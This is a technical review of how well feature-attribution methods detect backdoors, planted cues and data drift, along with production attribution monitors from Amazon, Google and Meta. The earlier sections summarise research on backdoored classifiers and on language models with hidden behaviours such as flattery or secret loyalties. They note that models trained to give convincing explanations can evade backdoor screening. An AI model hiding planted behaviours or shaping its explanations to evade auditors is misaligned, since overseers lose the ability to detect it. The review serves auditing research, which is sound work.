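| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Spurious cue | 0.69–0.80 | 0.42–0.85 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Missing class | 0.43–0.69 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.40–0.74 |
| Blurred faces | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Integrated Gradients missed five of the six backdoored models on ordinary images, but it separated triggered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Auditors can only make this second comparison if they know the trigger, and then they could simply compare predictions, because the backdoored models get almost every triggered image wrong. The attributions also show where in the image the trigger is.

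Each map explains the class its own model predicts, and the trigger changes that class, which could account for some of the difference between maps. It can't account for all of it, because the missing-class models also predict a different class from the references on affected images, and most of the results for those models are close to chance.

Integrated Gradients had its worst result, 0.42, on the model trained with the cue in every image. Because that model was not trained on ordinary images, its maps may be just as unusual for them, which would make the two groups indistinguishable.

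### Attributions on images with a planted cue

Even on the right inputs, attribution methods can assign much of the score to the wrong features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) measured this with bird photographs in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They gave the photographs random labels and then altered only those with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network could be much more than 50% accurate only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all the attribution should fall on the region that the alteration affects.

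SHAP performed best of the five methods, putting 69% of the attribution on the altered region, which covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have put 40% there and a perfect one 100%, so SHAP scored about halfway between the two. The methods were also better at identifying the presence of a watermark than its absence, although a network can use either.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the attributions during training, which is a direct test of explanation drift. The networks' accuracy can rise only if they rely more on the alteration, so its share of the attribution should rise too. Only SHAP with a watermark showed this rise consistently. For most other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

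Their results for text were worse. They labelled beer reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Some researchers use a classifier's attention weights as attributions. This classifier was more than 97% accurate, but articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of its attention. In one variant of the experiment, the share on the decisive articles averaged 15.9% over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Two versions of that classifier could therefore have very different attention weights even though both relied on the same words.

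Attributions can also highlight a cue that the model ignores. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared normal networks with ones that relied on a planted cue, such as a text tag. It scored how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue. On dog photographs with a tag, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 for networks that didn't, so an auditor would have had reason to suspect both.

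They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps and were warned about possible cues, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the one that relied on a cue. The only group to reject the model that relied on a cue, with a median of 2, had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's reliance on concepts the user names in advance.

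On images without the tag, the Integrated Gradients maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps do not reveal an unknown cue. These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that attribution maps can contain information about whether a network relies on a planted cue, even when people can't see it. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using computer-generated images of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart from a single Integrated Gradients map. They tested the classifier on networks it had not seen, using images that had no cue and came from classes the cue didn't affect. It was right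 59% to 69% of the time on one dataset and 98% to 100% on the other.

A method's failure under Denain and Steinhardt's rule therefore doesn't prove that its attributions are unchanged. But the classifier learned from 70 networks with the same planted cue, and an auditor looking for an unknown change has no such examples.

### Newer tests

The tests above date from 2021 and 2022 and use image networks or small text models. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make a more targeted comparison in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They train one image network on biased data, one on balanced data and one to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. For each network, they rank image regions by their typical attribution. They then test whether the biased network's ranking resembles the attribute predictor's, after controlling for the balanced network's ranking.

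When almost everyone with blond hair in the training photographs was a woman and almost everyone else was a man, the resulting correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97. It fell as Achara and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data, so it tracks how strongly hair colour and sex are linked in the data. However, the auditor has to suspect a bias involving sex in particular and know the sex of the people in the images. An auditor with those labels can also detect the bias by comparing accuracy between groups, and the attributions mainly help to locate it.

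Hasić and colleagues tested classifiers built on Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They planted shortcuts in a small share of the training inputs, such as a hospital marker on 6% of a set of chest X-rays with written reports. They then tested whether the attributions for inputs that triggered a shortcut stood out from the same model's attributions for other inputs. This comparison requires no reference models.

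| Method | AUROC, digits with text | AUROC, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| InterSHAP | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 0.99 | 1.00 |

InterSHAP and Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which Hasić and colleagues introduce, give one score to the whole image, one to the whole text and one to their interaction. These scores suit shortcuts that lie entirely in the image or entirely in the text. The samples were small, at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. The test also still depends on the probe inputs, which must contain the shortcut.

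Researchers have also planted behaviours in chatbots, but often to test tools other than attributions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and gave an AI investigator various tools to find them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied prompts for the target to continue. Tools that read or alter the target's activations helped less. None of the tools used input attributions, but the results again suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding inputs that bring out the behaviour.

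Comparing activations may avoid this difficulty in some cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that activation differences between original and fine-tuned models reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning, even on seemingly unrelated text. This worked for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But each model had trained intensively on one narrow topic, and mixing unrelated data into the training set may weaken the traces.

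### How realistic planted changes are

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to make each behaviour equally frequent across methods. The success of tools that read activations still varied widely. The tools often did worse when the relevant data were part of the original training instead of later fine-tuning. The study did not test input attributions, but the same problem could affect them. A detection rate for planted backdoors may therefore be a poor guide to detecting changes that arise in an ordinary update.

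*How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that planting a behaviour through narrow training can also reduce a language model's general abilities. An auditor might then detect this damage rather than the planted behaviour. This is less of a concern for Denain and Steinhardt's backdoors, which reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can check incoming texts for signs that someone is using it. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, screen each text that reaches a language-model classifier. They ask the model for a label and a short written reason, and flag the text if it has unusually little in common with the reason. They set the threshold using 256 clean examples, so they don't need to know the trigger. The method detected standard backdoors better than the others they tested, but it was less reliable when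 the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing reasons. Attributions have a similar weakness, since a developer can tune a model to change its explanations while keeping its accuracy.

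## Experiments with a fixed model and shifted data

A deployed model can go months without an update while the people it scores change. If the model and the background data stay fixed, any shift in the distribution of attributions must come from the new inputs or from randomness in the explainer. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring attributions before the true outcomes are known, such as when a lender must wait years to learn who repays. They argue that this detects changes that tests on inputs or predictions miss.

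### What a shift in attributions implies

Their main proposition is that two inputs with different predictions must differ in at least one Shapley value. This follows because an input's Shapley values sum to its prediction minus the background average, which is constant if the background is fixed.

The same reasoning applies to whole populations. Each applicant's prediction is the sum of their attributions plus the background average. If old and new applicants' attributions have the same joint distribution, their predictions must also have the same distribution. A shift in predictions therefore always comes with a shift in attributions.

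Comparing attributions one feature at a time can miss a shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis by Mougan Navarro (2025), gives an example that compares social groups but works equally well for old and new data. Let f = x₁ − x₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two inputs are independent in the old data and always equal in the new data. The prediction used to be −1, 0 or 1, and now it is always 0. Yet each feature's attribution is still +½ or −½ with equal probability, so testing each feature separately would find no change.

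The converse of the proposition is false. Mougan and colleagues take f = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ uniform between 1 and 2, and then swap the two ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, which is triangular on 1 to 3 with its peak at 2. (The paper gives it as uniform, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The attributions are xᵢ minus the background mean of xᵢ:

| Data | Background means | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
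|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| New | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| New | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

In the second row, neither feature's new range overlaps with its old one, so a single attribution identifies which dataset an input came from. A monitor that tracked only predictions would not detect the shift.

With a fixed model, attributions are a function of the inputs, so a shift in attributions implies a shift in inputs. An ideal detector with access to the inputs could therefore find any shift that is detectable from the attributions. Monitoring attributions can help only by leaving out changes that the model ignores or by putting the remaining changes in a form that a simple test can detect.

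### Refreshing the background can erase the signal

If a team recomputes the background on the new data (last row of the table), the two features' attributions are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. This is the same distribution as before the swap, so no test on attributions could detect the shift.

The proposition fails here because the average prediction is no longer constant. If every applicant's income shortfall rises by 1 and the lender still uses the model 2x₁ + x₂, every risk score rises by 2 and the average goes from 3 to 5, the level at which the lender refuses applicants. With the old background, the average attributions are (2, 0), which correctly assigns the whole rise to income. With a refreshed background, the attributions have the same distribution as before, although the lender is refusing far more applicants.

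Refreshing the reference data can also change an attribution. In another example by Mougan and colleagues, the correlation between two inputs rises from 0 to ρ while each input's own distribution stays the same. They show that a linear model's Shapley values change if the conditional version of v(S) is used and estimated from the new data. For f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs, the attribution of x₁ changes from x₁ to x₁ + ½ρ(x₁ − x₂). For an applicant with inputs (1, −1), it rises from 1 to 1.2 when ρ = 0.2, although the model and the application are the same. With standard Shapley values and a fixed background, the attribution stays at 1.

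Some software keeps the reference fixed automatically. *Explanation Shift*, an earlier preprint by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), uses a version of SHAP for decision trees that fills in missing features according to how many training rows went down each branch. The tree stores these counts, so they change only if someone retrains it.

John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, recommends updating the background data. The study covers lending data from 2015 to 2024 and reports that a sliding window of recent borrowers kept feature importance steadier from year to year than a static background did. The evidence is weak. John retrained the models every year, so changes in both the model and the data affect the results. The paper doesn't name the dataset and describes the recession in it as simulated. It also treats steadier explanations as better without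 testing their fidelity. Fidelity under drift needs separate tests, such as those researchers have run on fraud data.

The steadiness may come from the erasure described above. In a linear model, a feature's average absolute attribution grows as the population moves away from a fixed background, but if the background is refreshed, it depends only on how spread out the population is. For an individual, though, refreshing the background can change the explanation even when the application stays the same, as it did for the lender's applicant. A team that wants to compare applicants with their current peers can use a second, up-to-date background for that and keep the old one for monitoring.

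### A classifier that compares attributions

Mougan and colleagues turn the idea into a detector by training a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones:

1. Train the model f on the training data, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Compute attributions for held-out rows from the same source as the training data. Using the training rows themselves could produce a difference that comes only from overfitting.
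3. Compute attributions for the new rows, which need no labels.
4. Label the first set 0 and the second set 1, and train a second classifier on half of the combined attributions to predict the label.
5. Measure the classifier's AUC (another name for AUROC) on the other half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart. In the swapped-range example, the AUC would be 1 with the old background and 0.5 with the refreshed one.

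The AUC measures how separable the two sets are, which is different from statistical significance. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new rows in the test half, chance alone would rarely take the AUC above 0.525. With 50,000 of each, it would rarely take it above about 0.504. A large firm could therefore get a significant result every month from shifts too small to matter, so it would do better to choose a minimum AUC in advance.

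The second classifier is usually a logistic regression, so its coefficients indicate which features' attributions have shifted. To see which coefficients are unusual, Mougan and colleagues train the detector 1,000 times on random samples of the original population and 1,000 times on samples of the new one. They then compare the two sets of coefficients for each feature.

A logistic regression can miss a shift in the attributions because it only compares weighted sums of them. Take f = x₁ + x₂ again, with standard normal inputs whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.8. The share of predictions above 3 rises from 1.7% to 5.7%. But the attributions remain symmetric around zero, so any weighted sum of them is as likely to be higher in the old data as in the new, and the AUC is 0.5. The proposition guarantees that the attributions have shifted, but not that a particular classifier will detect the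 shift. A classifier based on decision trees could detect it in this example.

### Tests on synthetic data

The thesis has three experiments with 50,000 rows in each dataset. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Change in the data | Inputs, one at a time | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two inputs rises from 0 to 0.2 | No shift found | Shift found | Shift found |
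| A feature that the target doesn't depend on rises by 1 | Shift found | No shift found | No shift found |
| Two inputs swap ranges | Shift found | No shift found | Shift found |

The 2023 preprint reports the top result for prediction-based detectors, but the thesis does not. The thesis also doesn't report the bottom result for inputs, which is obvious because the ranges don't overlap.

Only the attributions detect the first and third changes without also flagging the second. The contrast looks most dramatic in the first test, where the p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the two inputs and below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for their attributions. However, the target in that test was x₁x₂ plus a little noise. If the model learned the product exactly, both Shapley values equal ½x₁x₂, which is half of the prediction, so the attributions contain no information that the prediction lacks. The third test is the only one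 where attributions detect a change that predictions miss, and this is an advantage only if someone needs to know that the ranges swapped.

A further test adds a third feature, so that the target is x₁x₂ + x₃, and varies the correlation ρ between the first two. Variation in x₃ partly hides the change in x₁x₂, which makes the prediction a less sensitive signal, while attributions separate the contribution of x₃ from that of the other two features. Mougan Navarro scores each detector by how strongly its output correlates with ρ. The first column of numbers below gives the results. The other two come from a test on real data, where the detector's output should rise with the share of people from a group absent from the training data.

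| Detector | Changed correlation | Unseen group, logistic regression model | Unseen group, XGBoost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Change in the ranking of features | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
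| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. The ranking measure, which some commercial monitoring tools use for their drift alerts, compares how the features rank by importance.

On the synthetic data, attributions beat the Wasserstein distance by only 0.99 to 0.97. The poor results for inputs are less informative, because testing each input separately can't detect a changed correlation. If the classifier on inputs was a logistic regression, like the one on attributions, it couldn't detect the change either, because of the same symmetry as before. A classifier that could use the product of two inputs would probably have found it easily.

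The score also ignores scale, because it is a correlation. A detector whose AUC rose linearly from 0.500 to 0.501 as ρ increased would score 1. A table of how often each detector raises an alarm, with and without a shift, would be more useful for choosing a detector.

### Unseen groups and census data

In the real-data test, the model learned to predict income from data on white people only, and the new data included a growing share of another ethnic group. Ethnicity was not among the model's features. The KS test on inputs was the simplest detector and performed best, although the thesis notes that its lead over attributions was not statistically significant.

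The close result makes sense for a linear model, where a feature's attribution is a rescaled copy of the feature. Rescaling doesn't affect a KS test or a decision tree, so they give the same result on the attribution as on the input, whether the weight is 10 or 0.001. Attributions hide shifts in features with a weight of exactly zero, but a shift in a feature that barely affects the predictions can still be detected. Logistic regression behaves the same way unless it penalizes large coefficients.

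The shift was also hard to detect in absolute terms. When half of the new data came from Asian people, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.63 for every combination of seven model types and six detector types. In a related test, very simple models, such as decision trees of depth 1 or 2, showed almost no shift. They use few features, so most differences between groups can't affect their attributions.

In a larger test, Mougan Navarro trained models on 2014 census data from California and applied them to 2018 data from each US state and Puerto Rico. For predicting employment, the AUC was below 0.60 in almost every state but higher in Puerto Rico, where citizenship and military service contributed most to the difference. For predicting whether someone had moved house, it was below 0.70 everywhere except Puerto Rico. For a third task, which the preprint describes as predicting income and the thesis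 as predicting commuting time, Kansas stood out instead. The population differences between states are much the same whatever the model predicts, so a detector that uses only inputs can't show that one model is more affected by them than another.

The census records include the true answers, so researchers could test whether the alarm is worth acting on by plotting the AUC for each state against the change in the model's accuracy there.

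### Whether the detector finds changed behaviour

Because the model is fixed, its output for any given input stays the same, although Mougan and colleagues write that their method detects when a new dataset "changes the model's behavior". In the swapped-range example, anyone who appeared in both datasets would get the same prediction and, with the old background data, the same attribution.

The mix of cases that the model handles has changed, which can still be worth knowing. For example, a lender's refusal rate might stay at 20% while the most common reason for refusal changes from low income to a poor credit record. The lender's compliance team would want to know this, but a chart of refusal rates wouldn't show it.

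The 2022 workshop version of Mougan's *Explanation Shift* presented attributions as a potentially better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing methods. But the later versions say that the method can't predict a loss of performance, because no method can do so reliably without labels or further assumptions. In particular, the detector misses any concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

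Using the AUC to detect a loss of accuracy can produce both false alarms and misses. In the swapped-range example, the AUC is 1, but the model is as accurate as before because the target is still x₁ + x₂ plus noise. A miss occurs if the true risk of the lender's applicants changes from 2x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 2x₂ while the distribution of their inputs stays the same. If the two inputs are independent with equal means and a standard deviation of 1, the model's average squared error rises by 2, but the AUC stays at 0.5.

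The thesis does include a test in which attributions change under concept drift. It trains one model on the old relation and another on the new one, and their Shapley values differ. But training the second model requires labels for the new data, and because the test compares two models, it doesn't show that monitoring a fixed model can detect concept drift.

### Dividing a prediction shift among its causes

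A high AUC doesn't show how much a shift has changed a lender's risk scores. Other methods divide a measured change in the predictions among possible causes, so they attribute little of it to a shift in a feature with a tiny weight.

Ordinary Shapley values can already do this if the background is the old data, because the average attributions over the new data then sum to the change in the average prediction. In the earlier example, the average attributions are (2, 0), so the first feature accounts for the whole rise in the average risk score from 3 to 5.

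*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) generalizes the idea to other measures of change and to groups of data points. Its method, GroupShapley, pairs each new row with an old one. It switches a group of values, such as one feature on one day, from old to new and measures the distance between the resulting predictions and the original ones. Each group's share of the drift is the average change it makes to this distance over all orders of switching, and the shares sum to the total drift.

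Shanbhag and colleagues tested GroupShapley on a salary formula in which location made a difference of $20,000 and each year of experience added $100. They planted a fault in the data for the second of three days: "springfield" was written without its capital letter, so the model treated everyone as living in the other town. GroupShapley identified location as the cause on that day. So did an earlier method by Pinto and colleagues, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. But when Shanbhag and colleagues also shifted experience, the earlier method attributed most of the change to experience, although it hardly affected salaries. A tree-based classifier trained on attributions would probably have made the same mistake, because the attribution of experience is the number of years multiplied by 100, plus a constant.

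The shares GroupShapley assigns to features depend on how the user measures drift. In the earlier example of swapped ranges, switching x₁ to its new values raises the average prediction by 1, and switching x₂ lowers it by 1. If drift is the difference in averages, the shares are +1 and −1, which shows that two changes cancel. With the Wasserstein distance, switching either feature alone produces a distance of 1, but switching both produces 0. Each feature then adds 1 when switched first and removes 1 when switched second, so both shares are zero.

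Shanbhag and colleagues leave to future work the cases where predictions don't drift, but they give a good example of why these cases matter. If the hinge of a camera that supplies a face detector slowly fails, the detector may still find faces in the tilted images at first, while its attributions move to different pixels. That change could serve as an early warning. Explanation shift is meant for this situation, although Mougan and colleagues tested it only on tabular data.

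*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population rather than to individual features. Its method starts from a decision tree, whose average prediction depends only on the proportion of cases that take each branch.

For example, suppose a decision tree predicts a 20% chance of approval for applicants without a job, 50% for employed applicants who earn less than $50,000, and 90% for employed applicants who earn more. Between two years, the share of applicants with a job rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of employed applicants earning less than $50,000 falls from 50% to 25%. The average approval probability rises from 0.50 to 0.68. If only employment had changed, it would be 0.60, and if only incomes had changed, it would be 0.56. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes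 could be applied attributes 0.11 of the 0.18 rise to employment and 0.07 to incomes.

When the model is a forest, ShapShift examines one tree at a time and treats the change in the forest's average prediction within that tree's leaves as an additional factor. This factor's share is the unexplained part, and ShapShift picks the tree that makes it smallest. For other models, such as neural networks, it grows a new tree designed to keep this part small. Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between states and years in census data, and the unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the shift for every type of model.

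They also changed the proportions one at a time by reweighting the data and checked whether the effect on the average prediction matched each factor's share. The median correlation was above 0.998. Two alternatives based on optimal transport, which pairs old rows with new ones to minimize the total distance, scored 0.875 and 0.755 on neural networks. But the test for those methods moved data points instead of reweighting them, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

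The unexplained part can be small even when the chosen tree misses large changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the forest's average prediction rises by 0.1 in one leaf and falls by 0.1 in another of the same size, the unexplained part can be zero even though the tree explains neither change. The explanation of a shift can also depend on which tree is chosen. In a forest of 100 trees trained on breast cancer data, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% across trees. Before acting on an explanation, an analyst could check whether the main cause is the same in the five or ten trees with the smallest unexplained parts.

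## Monitoring attributions in systems in use

Most tests of explanation shift involve a change the researchers already know about. A firm that monitors a model in use has to work out whether anything has changed, and an engineer has to look into every alert. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all built attribution monitors into their cloud platforms, but only a few published cases describe a real fault found through attributions.

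### Amazon SageMaker's monitor

SageMaker is Amazon's platform for building and running machine-learning models. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how its monitor works:

1. The platform records the inputs and outputs of the deployed model.
2. A component called Clarify computes SHAP values for the training data and combines them into one importance score per feature.
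3. A scheduled job, which can run every hour, does the same for the recorded live inputs.
4. The job compares the two rankings of the features and raises an alert if they differ too much.

The comparison uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search engineers use to grade rankings. Let a(f) be feature f's score on the training data. If f₁, f₂, … is the order of the features in the training data and f′₁, f′₂, … is their order in the live data, then

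NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)]

A feature's training score counts in full if the feature ranks first in the live data, 63% if it ranks second and 50% if it ranks third. If the order is unchanged, the NDCG is 1. The monitor raises an alert if the NDCG falls below 0.90.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a college admissions model. The training scores are 0.70 for the SAT (an admissions test), 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The denominator is 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 1.04, and the six possible live orders give these results:

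| Order in the live data | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, grades, class rank | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, grades | 0.94 | No |
| Grades, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| Grades, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, grades | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, grades, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

Grades could therefore replace the SAT as the most important feature without triggering an alert. Some tolerance is useful because features with similar scores often swap places by chance, and these swaps barely change NDCG.

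With more features, though, the threshold can miss a serious fault. Suppose a model has ten features with training scores of 1.0, 0.9 and so on down to 0.1. If the top feature stops arriving and drops to last place while the others keep their order, NDCG is still 0.94. NDCG also uses only the order of the live scores, not their size. If every feature's live score fell by 99%, NDCG would still be 1.

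According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, an alert contains one NDCG score for each of the model's outputs but doesn't name the features responsible. An engineer has to compare the two sets of attribution scores to find them. The monitor is designed to detect changes in data, not to compare versions of a model. If a team recomputes the training attribution scores after every update, the monitor compares each version only with itself. The team would have to run both versions on the same inputs to see what the update changed.

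Nigenda and colleagues found that the recording changed processor and memory use by less than 1%. They tested alerts for bias but not for attributions. They say attribution drift can be an early sign of falling accuracy, and cite a case from Google as support.

### What the platforms offer now

Amazon closed the monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists the same date for Clarify. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools to replace the monitor. It lists attribution drift among their uses, but its instructions cover only data quality, model quality and bias.

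Google Cloud also deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, which computes attributions, in March 2026 and will shut it down in March 2027. Google suggests the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as alternatives. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* still lists attribution monitoring in a preview version of its monitor. The same page lists Explainable AI as a service customers pay for separately, so attribution monitoring may depend on the service that is closing.

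Microsoft also offers attribution drift monitoring as a preview, measured with NDCG. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* advises against using preview features in production. The feature drift metric in IBM's *Feature drift evaluation metric* tracks the values of important features, not their attributions, despite its similar name.

A team starting a new project may therefore have to build its own monitor. It could avoid the weaknesses of NDCG by setting a separate threshold for each feature, as Google's monitor does. According to *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021), Google compares each feature's average absolute attribution with its baseline value. The difference is in the same units as the prediction, and the alert identifies the feature.

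### Faults found in practice

In October 2019, a Google engineer received an alert that one feature of a recommendation model had suddenly become less important. Taly and Sato report that the model's accuracy had also dropped a lot. After the engineer retrained the model, it relied on two other features instead, and the loss in quality disappeared. It turned out that an infrastructure migration had left the original feature missing for many inputs.

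The drop in accuracy and the migration confirm the fault independently of the attributions. However, a count of missing values would probably have revealed it too, and Taly and Sato don't say whether Google had such a check. The fault changed the attributions, and the repair changed them again. An alert about the second change would have been a false alarm.

Taly and Sato also describe a failure that attribution monitoring would miss. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1, but the model outputs x₁. It is right whenever x₂ is 0, as in the training data, and wrong whenever x₂ is 1. The model ignores x₂, so the attribution to x₂ is always zero, and the attributions keep the same distribution as long as x₁ does. The relation between the inputs and the correct answer hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift, which a check on the inputs would detect. Taly and Sato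 recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions.

Meta uses attributions to look for the cause after another check has found a problem. Its advertising models predict how users will respond and train continuously on the results, so a corrupted feature can soon corrupt the training data as well. Engineers monitor the ratio of predicted to actual responses and investigate when it moves away from 1. Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, describe the next steps:

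1. Sample about 10,000 examples from the time of the problem and 10,000 from before it. Using the same hour on the previous day reduces the effect of daily cycles.
2. Run one saved version of the model on both samples, so that any difference comes from the data.
3. Replace each feature with a fixed default value and measure how much the prediction changes.
4. Give an expert the 30 features whose importance changed most between the samples.

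They tested the method on ten simulated faults and one modelled on a real fault. It ranked 15 of the 22 corrupted features (68%) in the top 30, including at least one in every case. For a model with 1,000 features, a random list of 30 would include about 3% of the corrupted ones. In the ten simulated cases, attributions found 13 of the 20 corrupted features, while a method that needs less computation and tracks each feature's correlation with the prediction found 7. The attributions tended to miss features that had mattered little before the fault.

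In the case based on a real fault, an encoding error made two features' vectors about 30,000 times too long, and the average prediction fell by 8.8%. The two features came first and second on the list. Checking vector lengths would also have found them, but with hundreds of data pipelines, it helps to have one method that works for every type of feature.

Three of the simulated faults changed the average prediction by less than 0.25%, so the ratio of predicted to actual responses might not have prompted an investigation. Monitoring attributions continuously could in principle catch such faults, but when Vishnampet and colleagues tried this, the alerts had low precision because corrupted features were hard to distinguish from other kinds of drift. They now use the continuous scores only to speed up investigations.

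In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) applied SHAP to a hospital model's errors instead of its predictions. The model predicted how long procedures would take, and they ran it on past records as if it were in use, swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was barely visible in the overall error, but it was visible in the attribution for one of the rooms. They also found a spike in the attribution for general anaesthesia, caused by a temporary problem with the hospital's data that they had not introduced.

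This is good evidence that attributions can reveal faults that a single accuracy figure hides. But researchers found these faults by inspecting charts of past data, so the study doesn't show how often an automatic alert would have been wrong. The method also needs the true outcomes, which a hospital has within hours.

Another hospital study, *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked SHAP values for a model that predicts which emergency patients need admission, and used COVID-19 as its example of drift. The pandemic is independent confirmation that something had changed, but everyone already knew about it, so the study is weak evidence that attributions would reveal a change nobody expected.

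### False alarms

Of these studies, only the one from Meta reports on false alarms from a continuous monitor, and it gives no figure. The false alarm rate matters because monitors run so often. A monitor that runs every hour and wrongly raises an alert 1% of the time would produce about 88 false alarms a year. If two real faults occurred that year and the monitor caught both, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

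Some alerts will also reflect real changes that need no repair. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists seasonal changes in users among the common causes of attribution drift. A team can estimate how many alerts to expect by running the monitor on data from several past months with no known faults. It can then set the threshold so that its engineers have time to investigate every alert.

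### Models that update continuously

Some models update after every new observation, so an attribution can be out of date almost immediately. Recomputing every past attribution after each update would usually take too much computing power. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Braun and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called CDLEEDS that detects which attributions are out of date.

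Because an input's Shapley values sum to its prediction minus a baseline output, CDLEEDS can monitor this difference instead of computing any attributions. It groups similar inputs and keeps up to 200 recent differences for each group. A t-test then compares the older half with the newer half, and a significant result means the group's attributions need recomputing.

This test misses changes that cancel out. When the lender's two weights swap, the applicant's score and the average score both stay the same. CDLEEDS would therefore keep the old attribution of (2, 1), although the correct one is now (1, 2). It would be more likely to detect the update in groups of applicants whose two values differ.

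Haug and colleagues tested the method with 100 inputs from each of four datasets and a logistic regression model:

| Dataset | Recalculations avoided | Average error in the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bank-Marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity | 56% | 0.11 |

The CDLEEDS paper calls the errors negligible because some attributions are as large as 17.5 or −24, but the typical attribution would be a better comparison than the largest. A comparison between CDLEEDS and a fixed schedule would also help. Recomputing at every 25th step would avoid 96% of the recalculations too, and the experiment doesn't show whether CDLEEDS chooses better times to recompute.

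None of the four tests used a deployed system. In three of them, Haug and colleagues created the drift by shuffling the values of the most informative features. The fourth used the TüEyeQ data, which come from an IQ study in which the type of task changed between blocks. That drift is natural, but it is abrupt and its timing is known.

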